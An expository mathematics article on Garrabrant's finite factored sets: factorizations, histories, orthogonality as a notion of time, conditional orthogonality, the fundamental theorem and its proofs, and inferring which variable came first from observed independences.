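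The sizes of the parts of a partition therefore add up to the size of S, while the numbers of parts in the factors of a factorization multiply to give it. This is why some sets have far fewer factorizations than partitions. A set of seven elements has 877 partitions but only one factorization, because 7 is prime. For the same reason, we can combine factorizations of two sets into a factorization of their product, by collecting the factors of both, but not into one of their disjoint union. For example, the disjoint union of a three-element set and a four-element set has seven elements, so it has only the trivial factorization, even if we start with a non-trivial factorization of the four-element set.

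### Counting the factorizations

To count the factorizations of a set of n elements, we first find all the ways to write n as a product of whole numbers greater than 1, ignoring order. OEIS Wiki's *Multiplicative partitions* lists these products for small numbers. For 6 they are 6 itself and 2 × 3.

For each product, we can arrange the n elements in a grid of that shape in n! ways, but many arrangements give the same factorization. In a grid of two rows and three columns, we can reorder the rows in 2! ways and the columns in 3! ways without changing which elements share a row or a column. That leaves 6!/(2! × 3!) = 60 factorizations. If two sides of the grid have the same length, we can also exchange them, so a 2 × 2 grid gives 4!/(2! × 2! × 2!) = 3 factorizations.

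In general, if the product uses the distinct sizes a₁, …, aₖ, and size aⱼ occurs bⱼ times, the number of factorizations of that shape is

n! / [(a₁!)^b₁ · b₁! · … · (aₖ!)^bₖ · bₖ!].

We then add the results for all the products:

| Size of set | Products | Factorizations of each shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4; 2 × 2 | 1; 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6; 2 × 3 | 1; 60 | 61 |
| 8 | 8; 2 × 4; 2 × 2 × 2 | 1; 840; 840 | 1,681 |
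| 12 | 12; 2 × 6; 3 × 4; 2 × 2 × 3 | 1; 332,640; 3,326,400; 9,979,200 | 13,638,241 |

A prime n can't be written as a product of smaller numbers, so the total is n!/n! = 1. Even among composite n, the total sometimes falls as n grows. A set of 21 elements has about 1.7 × 10^15 factorizations, but a set of 22 has only about 1.4 × 10^13, because the one non-trivial shape for 22 has a factor with eleven parts, so we divide by 11!.

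Garrabrant expected to find these totals in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), where mathematicians check whether anyone has studied a sequence before. It held more than 300,000 sequences but not this one. He was puzzled that nobody appeared to have studied a concept that seemed so natural to him. He added the sequence on 30 April 2021 as A338681, *The number of factorizations of an n-element set* (Garrabrant, 2021).

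Group theorists had already studied the concept under another name. In *Intransitive Cartesian decompositions preserved by innately transitive permutation groups* (2004), Baddeley, Praeger and Schneider define a "Cartesian decomposition" in almost the same words and credit the idea to L. G. Kovács, who called it a system of product imprimitivity. They wanted to know which groups of permutations preserve such a decomposition. Their paper *Identifying Cartesian decompositions preserved by transitive permutation groups* uses the 2 × 3 grid as an example. The permutations that preserve the grid are the 12 reorderings of its rows and columns, which are the duplicates we removed when we divided 6! by 12. Garrabrant used the concept as a foundation for time and independence.

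### The factors that settle a question

Given a factorization, we can ask which factors a variable depends on. A set C of factors generates a partition P if the values of the factors in C always determine which part of P an element is in. If the factors are X and Y, they generate Z together, but neither does alone.

Garrabrant defines generation using a chimera function, which combines two elements s and t into one that has the values of s for the factors in C and the values of t for all other factors. Exactly one such element exists because B is a factorization. C generates P if, for every s and t, the combined element is in the same part of P as s. For example, combining the first bit of 01 with the second bit of 10 gives 00. The bits of 01 differ and those of 00 match, so 01 and 00 are in different parts of Z, and the first bit alone does not generate Z.

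The history of P, written h(P), is the smallest set of factors that generates P. A smallest one always exists. Suppose C and D both generate P, and let s and t be any two elements. Start from s and change every factor outside D to its value in t. The result is in the same part of P as s, because D generates P. Now change every factor outside C to its value in t. The result is still in that part, because C generates P. Only the factors in both C and D still have their values from s, so C ∩ D also generates P. The history is therefore the intersection of all the generating sets.

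This argument assumes we can change some factors without changing the others. If we treated X, Y and Z all as factors, {Z} and {X, Y} would each determine whether the bits match, but their intersection, the empty set, would not. The question would then have no smallest generating set, so its history would be undefined.

Two definitions complete the basic theory:

- P and Q are **orthogonal** if h(P) and h(Q) have no factor in common.
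- P is **before** Q if h(P) ⊆ h(Q), and strictly before Q if h(P) is also different from h(Q).

Garrabrant uses "orthogonal" for this relation between partitions and keeps "independent" for probabilities.

### Two histories for the same bit

We can now compare two factorizations of the same four elements:

| | Factors X and Y | Factors X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| History of the first bit, X | {X} | {X} |
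| History of the second bit, Y | {Y} | {X, Z} |
| History of the XOR, Z | {X, Y} | {Z} |
| Orthogonal pair | X and Y | X and Z |
| Strict order | X and Y before Z | X and Z before Y |

The factors X and Y describe tossing two coins and then checking whether they match, while X and Z describe tossing one coin for the first bit and another to decide whether the second bit copies or reverses the first. The four elements and the three questions are the same in both cases. But the second bit is orthogonal to the first when the factors are X and Y, and strictly after it when they are X and Z.

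With the single-factor factorization, every question that has more than one answer has the same history, so no two of them are orthogonal and none is strictly before another.

Ties also occur under the other factorizations. Of the fifteen partitions of the set, the one with a single part has an empty history, because we need no information to answer a question with only one possible answer. Two partitions are the factors themselves. The other twelve, including "are both bits 1?", have both factors in their history, so each of the twelve is weakly before the other eleven.

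Garrabrant told Filan that B stands for "basis", and that choosing a factorization means choosing which variables are primitive and which are built from them. When he models a causal situation, he mostly thinks of the factors as independent sources of randomness, so they need not correspond to the nodes of a causal graph. In the story about copying or reversing, a graph might have an arrow from the first bit to the second, but the factors would be the first bit and the other coin, which might not appear in the graph.

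### Which cells can affect which

The transcript of the 2021 talk from MIRI applies these definitions to the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

The starting board has 7 × 7 cells. The cells beyond its edges are unknown, so Garrabrant considers only the later cells whose state the starting board determines. The board therefore shrinks to 5 × 5 cells after one step, 3 × 3 after two and a single cell after three. Let S be the set of all complete runs. The rules are deterministic, so each starting board gives exactly one run, and S has 2^49 elements. S has 49 factors, one for each cell of the starting board. Each factor is the yes-or-no question of whether that cell was alive at the start.

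Whether a given cell is alive at a later time is also a partition of S. Its history consists of the starting cells that can affect it. After one step, these are the cell itself and its eight neighbours. After t steps, they are the (2t + 1)² starting cells at most t rows and t columns away. A cell that never affects the outcome would not belong to the history, so Garrabrant built small patterns to check that each of these cells matters in some run.

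The slides published with MIRI's transcript give tests for the two relations. A cell P at time p is strictly before a cell Q at time q exactly when p < q and the cells are at most q − p rows and at most q − p columns apart. P and Q are orthogonal exactly when they are more than p + q rows or more than p + q columns apart.

We number the columns of the 7 × 7 board from −3 to 3 and consider only cells in the middle row. At time 1, the cells in columns −2 and 1 are orthogonal because the first depends on columns −3 to −1 of the starting board and the second on columns 0 to 2. At time 2, the cell in column −1 depends on columns −3 to 1. Its history contains the whole history of the time-1 cell in column −2, so it is after that cell. It is not after the time-1 cell in column 1, which also depends on column 2, but the two are not orthogonal either because they share some starting cells. Two cells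 that share starting cells can become orthogonal once we know the state of the shared cells, which requires a conditional version of the definition.

Garrabrant compares histories to past light cones in physics. The past light cone of an event contains everything that could have affected it without a signal travelling faster than light. If one event can affect another, the first event's past light cone lies inside the second's. An event can have an earlier clock reading than another without being in its past, as with the cells in columns 1 and −1.

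At the talk, the mathematician David Spivak asked how Garrabrant could tell that such an enormous set had this factorization. Garrabrant replied that he had defined it, and that the same set had an "obnoxious number" of other factorizations.

### Does this order deserve to be called time?

Inclusion of histories behaves in some ways like "no later than". If P is before Q and Q is before R, then P is before R. If P and Q are both before R, so is the combined question whose answer consists of the answers to P and Q. The history of P also consists of exactly the factors that are before P. Garrabrant acknowledges that this is circular, but he thinks it partly justifies the names.

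He puts more weight on a lemma that describes time without using histories: P is before Q exactly when every partition orthogonal to Q is also orthogonal to P.

For one direction, suppose h(P) lies inside h(Q). Then any partition whose history shares no factor with h(Q) shares none with h(P). For the other direction, suppose P is not before Q. Then some factor b is in h(P) but not in h(Q). The history of b is {b}, so b is orthogonal to Q but not to P, and the condition fails.

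With the factors X and Z, for example, only the one-part partition is orthogonal to the second bit. It is also orthogonal to the first bit, so the first bit is before the second. The second bit is not before the first, because Z is orthogonal to the first bit but not to the second.

The lemma lets us interpret time as the accumulation of connections, since anything orthogonal to a later variable is also orthogonal to an earlier one. Garrabrant believes that this interpretation is natural and does not depend on factored sets. However, it requires considering every partition. If we considered only the two bits, neither would be orthogonal to anything on our list, so each would satisfy the lemma's condition for being before the other. We need Z to determine which comes first, and someone who started with only two variables might never consider it.

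In the example of the woman with the umbrella, this order differs from clock time. The three factors are her umbrella decision, her plan for tomorrow and the weather. They allow 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations, some of which lead to the same world. The history of tomorrow's transport consists of her plan and the weather, so the weather is strictly before the transport. A Cartesian frame could express this only if we supplied the order of events ourselves. But the umbrella decision is orthogonal to the weather, so neither is before the other, although she decides before dawn and the rain falls during the day. The order records only whether one variable's history includes all of another's, not dates or durations.

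Garrabrant uses "causal" and "temporal" interchangeably in the talk, but "causal order" would also be an imperfect name, because a coarser description is never later than a finer one. With the factors X and Y, the first bit is strictly before the complete pair of bits, but it is part of the pair and does not cause it. Garrabrant wants the order to have this property because a player who thinks ahead has a rough picture of the outcome before the outcome happens. He told Filan that treating the rough picture as earlier might remove some apparent loops in which a future event influences the choice that leads to it.

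In Newcomb's problem, the order differs even more from the order in physical time. If the predictor is never wrong, "what did it predict?" and "what did the agent choose?" are the same partition of the possible worlds. They therefore have the same history, and neither is strictly before the other, even though the predictor fills the boxes first. Garrabrant distinguishes logical time from physical time, and thinks the problem seems circular only because the two appear to run in different directions.

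A different factorization can even reverse the order. Suppose a machine starts with two bits, keeps the first, and replaces the second with the XOR of both. If the starting bits X and Y are the factors, the new bit Z is after the old bit Y. But the machine loses no information, so the final bits X and Z also form a factorization, and under that one Y is after Z. For this machine, the direction of time depends entirely on which factorization we choose, and the set of runs alone gives us no reason to prefer one. We can't reverse the Game of Life in this way, because an empty board and a board with one live cell both become empty after one step. The later cells don't identify the run, so they can't be the factors.

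## Two coins known to match: conditional orthogonality and the fundamental theorem

We toss two coins independently and write 0 for tails and 1 for heads. A friend who has seen both coins then tells us that they match. Before this news, looking at the first coin would not have helped us guess the second, but now we can learn both by looking at the first.

The ordinary history can't reflect this change. The two coins are the factors and each coin's history contains only that coin, so the coins remain orthogonal whatever our friend tells us. We need a history that depends on an event, meaning a set of elements that we know contains the true one. Here the event is E = {00, 11}.

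### Why the history has to grow

We can't adapt the old definition of history just by ignoring the elements outside E, because there may be no smallest set of factors that determines a variable's value within E. Take the variable for how the first coin landed. Within E, the set containing only the first coin determines it, but so does the set containing only the second. A smallest set would have to be contained in both, so it would be empty, and the empty set doesn't determine how the coin landed.

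Garrabrant therefore adds a second condition. A set C of factors generates a variable X given E if:

1. within E, the values of the factors in C determine the value of X; and
2. whenever we take two elements of E and combine the C-values of one with the remaining values of the other, the result is also in E.

The conditional history h(X | E) is the smallest set of factors C that generates X given E. This requires two conditions: the factors in C must determine X within E, and E must be a product, with the factors in C on one side and all other factors on the other. Garrabrant and colleagues say that C "disintegrates" E when the second condition holds.

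If we combine the first coin of 00 with the second coin of 11, we get 01, where the coins don't match. So neither coin alone satisfies the second condition. The two together satisfy it because there are no other factors. Once we know that the coins match, the history of each coin therefore contains both coins.

The second condition, which doesn't mention X, requires that the news not tie any factor in C to a factor outside C. It also guarantees that a smallest set exists. The proof is the same as for ordinary histories, except that it uses the second condition to ensure that combining two elements of E always gives an element of E.

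### A third coin

Suppose we toss a third coin and again know only that the first two match, so the event is {000, 001, 110, 111}. If we take the third coin from one of these elements and the first two from another, the first two still match. The third coin's history therefore still contains only the third coin, so the third coin remains orthogonal to each of the others and to the pair.

The set containing the first and third coins does not generate the third coin given this event, although the third coin alone does. With no condition, a generating set still generates after we add factors to it. Under a condition it may not, because the condition can link an added factor to one outside the set.

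Other news about the three coins has other effects:

| What we know | History of first coin | History of second coin | History of third coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | first | second | third |
| the first two match | first, second | first, second | third |
| the first coin is 0 | none | second | third |
| all three match | all three | all three | all three |
| the number of heads is even | all three | all three | all three |

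Histories can also shrink. If we know that the first coin is 0, its value can no longer vary, so its history is empty. The history of the XOR of the first two coins then shrinks from both coins to just the second.

*A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* defines conditional histories in another way, using a factored space induced on the event itself. When the first two coins match, for example, we can treat them as a single factor with the values 00 and 11, and keep the third coin as a separate factor. The event is then a product of two factors, so we can find a variable's history there and then replace the merged factor with the two coins it came from.

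### Orthogonal given a variable

Two variables X and Y are orthogonal given an event E if h(X | E) and h(Y | E) have no factor in common. They are orthogonal given a variable Z if they are orthogonal given every value of Z. Garrabrant and colleagues call this relation "structural independence".

Orthogonality given Z requires orthogonality given every value of Z. Suppose Z is the question "are both coins heads?" If the answer is yes, we know both coins, so their histories are empty and they are orthogonal. If the answer is no, the possible elements are 00, 01 and 10. Combining the first coin of 10 with the second coin of 01 gives 11, which is not among them, so each coin's history contains both coins and the coins are not orthogonal given Z.

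Conditioning can also make two variables orthogonal. On the Game of Life board, take the cells in columns −1 and 1 of the middle row after one step. The first depends on the nine starting cells in columns −2 to 0, and the second on the nine in columns 0 to 2. Both depend on the three starting cells in column 0, so they are not orthogonal. Conditioning on the states of those three cells fixes them and leaves all other starting cells free. The history of each later cell then lies within the six starting cells on its own side, so the two histories do not overlap and the later cells are conditionally orthogonal.

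A variable X is orthogonal to itself given Y exactly when Y determines X, because X's history given each value of Y is empty only in that case. Without conditioning, only a constant is orthogonal to itself.

We could define time under a condition in the same way, by whether one conditional history contains another. Garrabrant gives this definition but mostly leaves the subject aside. He is unsure whether such comparisons have philosophical meaning when the two histories depend on different events.

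### Five rules

Conditional orthogonality obeys five rules, known as the compositional semigraphoid axioms. All of them may also be read with the words "given Z" added throughout, for any variable Z:

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | If X is orthogonal to Y, then Y is orthogonal to X. |
| Decomposition | If X is orthogonal to the pair (Y, W), then X is orthogonal to Y and to W. |
| Weak union | If X is orthogonal to the pair (Y, W), then X is orthogonal to Y given W. |
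| Contraction | If X is orthogonal to Y, and orthogonal to W given Y, then X is orthogonal to the pair (Y, W). |
| Composition | If X is orthogonal to Y and to W, then X is orthogonal to the pair (Y, W). |

The first four are the ordinary semigraphoid axioms. Mathematicians usually state them for disjoint sets of variables, but Garrabrant states them for partitions, without requiring disjointness.

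Symmetry is obvious. Decomposition and composition hold because the history of a pair is the union of the two histories, and X's history is disjoint from that union exactly when it is disjoint from each of them.

Weak union and contraction involve a change in what we know, and their proofs use two lemmas. The first is that if X and Y are orthogonal, learning the value of Y doesn't change the history of X. For example, learning how the third coin landed doesn't change the history of the first. The second is that the history of a pair (Y, W) is the history of Y combined with the history of W given each value of Y. For example, if Y is the first coin and W is the XOR of the first two, the history of Y is the first coin and the history of W given either value of Y is the second coin, so the history of the pair is both coins.

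To prove contraction, suppose X is orthogonal to Y, and orthogonal to W given Y. By the second lemma, the history of (Y, W) is the union of the history of Y and the histories of W given each value of Y. X's history is disjoint from the history of Y by the first assumption. By the first lemma, conditioning on Y doesn't change X's history, so the second assumption implies that it is also disjoint from the histories of W given each value of Y.

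For weak union, suppose X is orthogonal to the pair (Y, W). Then X is orthogonal to W, so conditioning on a value of W doesn't change X's history. The history of Y given any value of W is contained in the history of the pair, which is disjoint from X's history. So X is orthogonal to Y given W.

### The rule that probability breaks

Probabilistic independence satisfies the first four rules but not composition. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with an encrypted message. The key is a string of random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and the ciphertext is the bitwise XOR of the message and the key. The message is independent of the key. It is also independent of the ciphertext, because every ciphertext is equally likely whatever the message is. But the key and the ciphertext together determine the message, so the message is not independent of the pair.

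Orthogonality satisfies composition here because the message is not orthogonal to the ciphertext. If the factors are the message and the key, the history of the ciphertext contains both. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish independence, which concerns whether one variable provides information about another, from structural independence, which concerns whether the same source of randomness influences both.

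No choice of factors makes the message orthogonal to both the key and the ciphertext. With the message and the ciphertext as factors, for example, the message is orthogonal to the ciphertext but no longer to the key. If it were orthogonal to both, then by composition it would be orthogonal to the key and ciphertext together. Since these determine the message, decomposition would make the message orthogonal to itself, which is possible only if the message never varies.

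### Independence in every distribution

Orthogonality and independence differ, but Garrabrant's fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects them exactly. The theorem concerns probability distributions in which the factors are independent. In these distributions, the probability of each element is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. For two coins, these are the distributions we get by choosing a bias for each coin and tossing them separately.

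According to the theorem, X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, in every such distribution and for all values x, y and z,

P(x, z) · P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) · P(z).

This equation is conditional independence written without division, so it also makes sense when P(z) = 0. The theorem plays the same role for factored sets as the classical d-separation theorem does for causal graphs. The implication from orthogonality to independence is called soundness, and the converse is called completeness.

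We can test the theorem on the matching coins. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that the first coin lands on 0 and 1, and let q₀ and q₁ be the same for the second. The event "the first coin is 0 and the coins match" has probability p₀q₀. So does "the second coin is 0 and the coins match", and so does the event that both are 0. The coins match with probability p₀q₀ + p₁q₁. Independence would therefore require

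(p₀q₀)² = p₀q₀(p₀q₀ + p₁q₁),

which simplifies to p₀q₀p₁q₁ = 0. This holds only if at least one of the coins always lands the same way. In every other case the coins are dependent given that they match, as we would expect from their overlapping histories.

The word "every" matters more in the last row of the table of three coins. If all three coins are fair and we know that the number of heads is even, the four possible elements are equally likely, so the first two coins are independent even though their histories overlap. If the third coin instead lands on heads nine times in ten, an even number of heads usually means that the third coin is heads and exactly one of the others is too. The first two coins then match with probability only 0.1, so they are dependent. They were independent in the first case only because the third coin was fair.

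### Polynomials that factor and polynomials that don't

Garrabrant's proof turns events into polynomials. Treat p₀, p₁, q₀ and q₁ as variables in the algebraic sense, without assuming that p₀ + p₁ = 1. The characteristic polynomial of an event has one term for each element in the event, and each term is the product of the variables for that element's factor values:

| Event | Characteristic polynomial |
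|---|---|
| the first coin is 0 | p₀q₀ + p₀q₁ = p₀(q₀ + q₁) |
| the coins match | p₀q₀ + p₁q₁ |
| any outcome | (p₀ + p₁)(q₀ + q₁) |

If we substitute actual probabilities for the variables, we get the probability of the event.

The first and third polynomials factor into one part for each coin, but the second does not. Any factorization of it would put the first coin's variables in one factor and the second coin's in the other, giving (ap₀ + bp₁)(cq₀ + dq₁) for some numbers a, b, c and d. The terms p₀q₀ and p₁q₁ require ac = 1 and bd = 1, so none of the four numbers is 0. But then the product also contains p₀q₁, which stands for an outcome where the coins don't match.

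In general, the polynomial of an event factors exactly as the event splits into a product. With a third coin, whose variables are r₀ and r₁, the event that the first two match has the polynomial (p₀q₀ + p₁q₁)(r₀ + r₁), and neither factor can be factored further. The first factor covers the two coins that must match, and the second covers the third coin, which the event does not constrain.

Soundness now takes only a little algebra. Suppose X and Y are orthogonal given z, and let C be the history of X given z. Then the polynomial of z is a C-part times a part for the remaining factors. Restricting z to a value of X changes only the C-part, and restricting it to a value of Y changes only the other part. The two sides of the independence equation therefore contain the same four parts in a different order. For the first and third coins given that the first two match, both sides are

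p₀q₀ · r₀ · (p₀q₀ + p₁q₁) · (r₀ + r₁).

Since the two sides are equal as polynomials, they are equal for all probabilities.

Completeness is harder to prove. Suppose the independence equation holds in every distribution that makes the factors independent. We first need to show that its two sides are the same polynomial. This doesn't follow immediately, because different polynomials can agree on all probabilities. For example, p₀ + p₁ and 1 are different polynomials, but they are equal whenever p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of a coin's two outcomes.

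Garrabrant solves this problem by rescaling. Any positive values of the variables, such as p₀ = 3 and p₁ = 1, can be divided by their sum to get probabilities, in this case 3/4 and 1/4. Doing this for each factor multiplies both sides of the equation by the same number, so the equation holds for all positive values, not only those that add up to 1. These values form an open set: each of them can vary slightly in any direction without leaving the set. A polynomial that is zero on an open set is zero everywhere, so the difference between the two sides is the zero polynomial.

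The remaining step goes from this identity back to histories. Suppose some factor b belongs to the histories of both X and Y given z. Let f be the irreducible part of z's polynomial that contains b's variables. The identity implies that f divides the product of the polynomials of "x and z" and "y and z", for all values x and y. Like a prime number, an irreducible polynomial that divides a product divides at least one of the terms multiplied. So f divides the polynomial of "x and z" for every x, or that of "y and z" for every y. If there were an x and a y for which f divided neither polynomial, it couldn't divide the product of the two.

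Suppose it holds for every x. Then restricting z to a value of X never restricts the group of factors that f covers, so the factors outside this group already generate X given z. Since b is in the group, it can't belong to X's history. This contradiction completes the proof.

For the matching coins, f is the whole polynomial p₀q₀ + p₁q₁. It would have to divide p₀q₀ · p₀q₀, which it does not.

### Changing the bias of one coin

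The 2024 paper contains a second proof of completeness, by co-author Matthias Mayer. Mayer examines what happens to a conditional probability when we change the distribution of a single factor, without factoring any polynomials.

A factor is irrelevant to an event A given an event E if changing only that factor's distribution never changes P(A | E), as long as E has positive probability before and after the change. Suppose the first two coins are fair and we know that they match. The first coin is then heads with probability 1/2. If we replace the second coin with one that lands heads 90% of the time, this probability rises to 0.9, so the second coin is relevant to the first given that they match. Changing the third coin has no effect, so it is irrelevant.

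Now suppose that A and B are independent given E in every distribution that makes the factors independent. Take two of these distributions, P and Q, which differ only in factor i. Their average also makes the factors independent, because only one factor's distribution changes. So A and B are independent given E under P, under Q and under the average. When we write out the three equations and cancel terms, we get

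(P(A | E) − Q(A | E)) · (Q(B | E) − P(B | E)) = 0.

At least one of the brackets must be 0, so no single change to factor i can affect the probabilities of both A and B.

This still allows one change to affect A and a different one to affect B. To rule that out, suppose the change from P to Q affects A. By continuity, all sufficiently similar changes affect A too, so none of them affects B. The effect on B is zero exactly when a certain polynomial is zero, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere. Factor i is therefore irrelevant to B.

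So every factor is irrelevant to at least one of A and B. Mayer then proves that the history of an event given E consists of exactly the relevant factors, so the two histories can't overlap. The result also holds for variables, because a variable's history is the union of the histories of its values.

The hardest step is showing that the relevant factors satisfy the second condition in the definition of conditional history, that E must split into a product. This step also justifies the condition better than the need for a smallest set does. The definition picks out exactly the factors whose probabilities can affect the variable's distribution once we know E, and we could find those factors without the theory of factored sets by changing one coin's probabilities at a time.

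### How many distributions do we need?

Completeness as stated requires X and Y to be independent given Z in every distribution that makes the factors independent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result, strong completeness, which requires this only throughout some non-empty open set of those distributions. For example, if X and Y are independent given Z for all coin biases within a thousandth of some starting point, then they are orthogonal given Z.

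The proof moves gradually from a distribution inside the small region to any other distribution, changing all the factors together. The difference between the two sides of the independence equation is then a polynomial in the distance travelled, of degree at most twice the number of factors. A non-zero polynomial has only finitely many zeros, but this one is zero at infinitely many points near the start, so it must be zero along the whole path.

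It follows that if two variables are not orthogonal, the distributions in which they are independent never fill even a small region. For example, without conditioning on anything, the first coin and the XOR of both coins have overlapping histories, so they are not orthogonal. They are independent exactly when p₀p₁(q₀ − q₁) = 0, that is, when the second coin is fair or the first always lands the same way. In the square of all possible pairs of biases, these cases form three lines, which have no area.

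Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate such a coincidence with a first coin that lands on 0 with probability 0.51, which they say makes it dependent on the XOR, but the bias has to be in the second coin. If the second coin is fair, the XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1 however the first coin lands, so the two are independent even when the first coin is biased.

Strong completeness doesn't allow us to infer orthogonality from a single observed independence. Data normally come from one distribution, and that distribution may lie on one of the lines. People often aim for biases that put it there, so we can't dismiss this as unlikely, as we might if the biases were random. Mints try to make fair coins, and a cryptographer makes each bit of a key 0 or 1 with equal probability so that the ciphertext will be independent of the message. *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* explains what the fundamental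 theorem implies for justifying inferring orthogonality from observed independence.

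## Two bits whose XOR is independent of the first: inferring which came first

A sender transmits one bit, X, over a noisy line, and a receiver gets a bit, Y. X is 1 with probability 0.4, and the line flips it with probability 0.1 whatever its value. The four possible worlds then have these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| X = 1 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Suppose an analyst has only this table and wants to know which bit came first. The bits are dependent, since Y is 1 with probability 0.9 when X is 1 and 0.1 when X is 0. But in a causal graph with these two nodes, an arrow in either direction fits the table. For the arrow from Y to X, Y is 1 with probability 0.42, and X is 1 with probability 6/7 when Y is 1 and 2/29 when Y is 0. A hidden common cause fits too. Pearl's method needs at least one more variable to choose among these three explanations.

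In his 2021 talk, Garrabrant said that starting from a given list of variables "has blinded us to the obvious next question", which is whether X is independent of the XOR of X and Y. This XOR, V, is 1 when the line flips the bit. V is 1 with probability 0.1 for both values of X (0.06/0.6 and 0.04/0.4), so X and V are independent. Y and V are dependent, because V is 1 with probability 1/7 when Y is 1 and 2/29 when Y is 0. Garrabrant infers from this difference between X and Y that X is before Y.

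### Models and orthogonality databases

The inference has to hold for every factored set that might underlie the data. Let Ω be the set of worlds that the analyst can tell apart, here the four cells of the table. A model of Ω is a finite factored set F = (S, B) together with a function f : S → Ω. The elements of S may contain details that the analyst can't see, so f may send several of them to the same world. The function also need not reach every world.

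A partition of Ω gives a partition of S, in which two elements share a part if f sends them to worlds that share a part. The history of X in the model is the history of the partition of S that X gives.

An orthogonality database is a pair D = (O, N) of lists of rules. Each rule is a triple (X, Y, Z) of partitions of Ω. If the triple is in O, then X and Y must be orthogonal given Z, and if it is in N, they must not be. A model satisfies D if it obeys all the rules. D is consistent if some model satisfies it, and complete if it has a rule for every triple. We write X <_D Y if X is strictly before Y in every model that satisfies D.

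A consistent database has infinitely many models, because we can keep adding factors that f ignores. A new rule can only eliminate models, so anything we infer from a few rules still holds when we add the rest, as long as the database remains consistent.

Inferring which bit came first requires only two rules: X is unconditionally orthogonal to V, and V is not orthogonal to itself, which means V varies. For any model that satisfies both, H_X, H_Y and H_V denote the histories of X, Y and V.

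1. Y and V together determine X, so H_X ⊆ H_Y ∪ H_V.
2. H_X and H_V have no factor in common, so H_X ⊆ H_Y.
3. X and Y together determine V, so the same reasoning gives H_V ⊆ H_Y.
4. V varies, so H_V contains at least one factor. This factor is in H_Y but not in H_X, so H_X is strictly smaller than H_Y.

X is therefore before Y in every model. The first step of the proof in Garrabrant's paper has the intersection of H_Y and H_V where it should have the union. With the intersection, H_X would lie inside H_V. Since the two share no factors, H_X would be empty and X could never vary.

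We must also check that the database is consistent, since otherwise the conclusion would be vacuous. Let S be Ω, let f leave every world unchanged, and let the factors be X and V. Both rules then hold. Setting the probabilities of the factors to 0.4 and 0.1 recovers the whole table.

One reader of the talk wondered whether the order depends on which two of the three variables we choose as factors. It does, but we have no choice here, because only one of the four factorizations of the four worlds makes X orthogonal to V, and its factors are X and V.

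### A message relayed twice

With a third bit, Garrabrant infers an order for a chain. Suppose the receiver sends Y over a second noisy line that flips it with probability 0.2, producing Z. A causal graph with the nodes X, Y and Z again does not determine the direction, as is true for any chain.

The database for this example has six rules:

| Orthogonal | Not orthogonal |
|---|---|
| X and V | X and Z |
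| X and Z, given Y | V and Z |
| V and Z, given Y | Z and itself, given Y |

The two relayed messages fit all six. For instance, Z is 1 with probability 0.44 if the first line worked and 0.56 if it flipped the bit, so V and Z are dependent. Once we know Y, neither X nor V provides further information about Z.

X is before Y for the same reason as in the two-bit example, and H_Y is the union of H_X and H_V. The proof that Y is before Z has three more steps.

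First, X and V determine each other once we know Y. Given either value of Y, the history of X therefore grows to all of H_Y, just as the history of each coin grew when we learned that two coins matched. Z is orthogonal to X given Y, so the factors in H_Y can't affect Z while Y stays fixed.

Second, X and Z are not orthogonal when Y is unknown, so some factor in H_X can affect Z, but only by changing Y. Z must therefore change with Y for at least some setting of the factors outside H_Y. Since every factor in H_Y can change Y, every one can affect Z, so H_Y ⊆ H_Z.

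Third, Z still varies when we know Y, so its history also contains a factor outside H_Y, and Y is strictly before Z.

To show that these rules are consistent, Garrabrant builds a model with twelve elements for the eight possible worlds. Its factors are X, V and a third with three values: "Z is 0", "Z is 1" and "Z copies Y". A reader proposed a smaller model with eight elements, in which the third factor is whether Y and Z match. This also works, and it fits the relay above, where the second line makes both kinds of error equally often. But if the second line turned a 1 into a 0 with probability 0.2 and a 0 into a 1 with probability 0.05, whether Y and Z match would depend on Y, and the smaller model couldn't produce the distribution. The larger model could, by giving the three values of its third factor probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75. This is one reason to let a model contain more elements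 than there are possible worlds.

### When the numbers match by accident

The proofs start from orthogonality, but the analyst has only observed independence in a single distribution, and the fundamental theorem doesn't allow us to infer orthogonality from that. The inference therefore requires a form of faithfulness, the assumption that X and V are independent because of how they came about and not by numerical coincidence.

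Without the assumption, other models fit the table equally well. Garrabrant and colleagues note that every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor, whose values are the visible worlds. In that model, neither bit is strictly before the other.

A less trivial rival comes from *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* (Lee and Spekkens, 2015), which catalogues the ways hidden bits can produce two visible bits. In it, X is 1 when two hidden bits, μ and λ, are both 1, and Y is 1 when μ and a third hidden bit, ν, are both 1. If μ, λ and ν are 1 with probabilities 7/15, 6/7 and 9/10, we get exactly the table above. But the history of X is now {μ, λ} and that of Y is {μ, ν}, so neither is before the other.

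In the rival model, X and V are independent only because of the particular values of the three probabilities. If ν were 1 with probability 0.8 instead, V would be 1 with probability 0.2 when X is 1 and about 0.09 when X is 0. In the noisy-line model, X and V are independent whatever the two probabilities are. Garrabrant and colleagues call a model a perfect map of a distribution, for a given family of variables, when the variables that are independent in the distribution are exactly those that are structurally independent in the model. The noisy-line model, whose factors are X and V, is a perfect map for X, Y and V, and the rival is not.

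Sometimes no model is a perfect map. Suppose the sender's bit is fair and the line still flips it with probability 0.1. Then Y is fair too, and V is 1 with probability 0.1 whatever the value of either bit. If we take both independences to be structural, we can prove that X is strictly before Y and that Y is strictly before X, so the database is inconsistent. The composition rule forbids this pattern of independences, as it did for the encrypted message.

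A commenter who writes as cousin_it pointed out how easily this happens. If two yes-or-no variables each have probability 1/2, each is independent of their XOR, however strongly they depend on each other. His example was whether a person is above the median height and whether the person is above the median age, which both have probability 1/2 by the definition of a median. An analyst who tested only height against the XOR would conclude that height comes before age, and one who tested only age would conclude the opposite.

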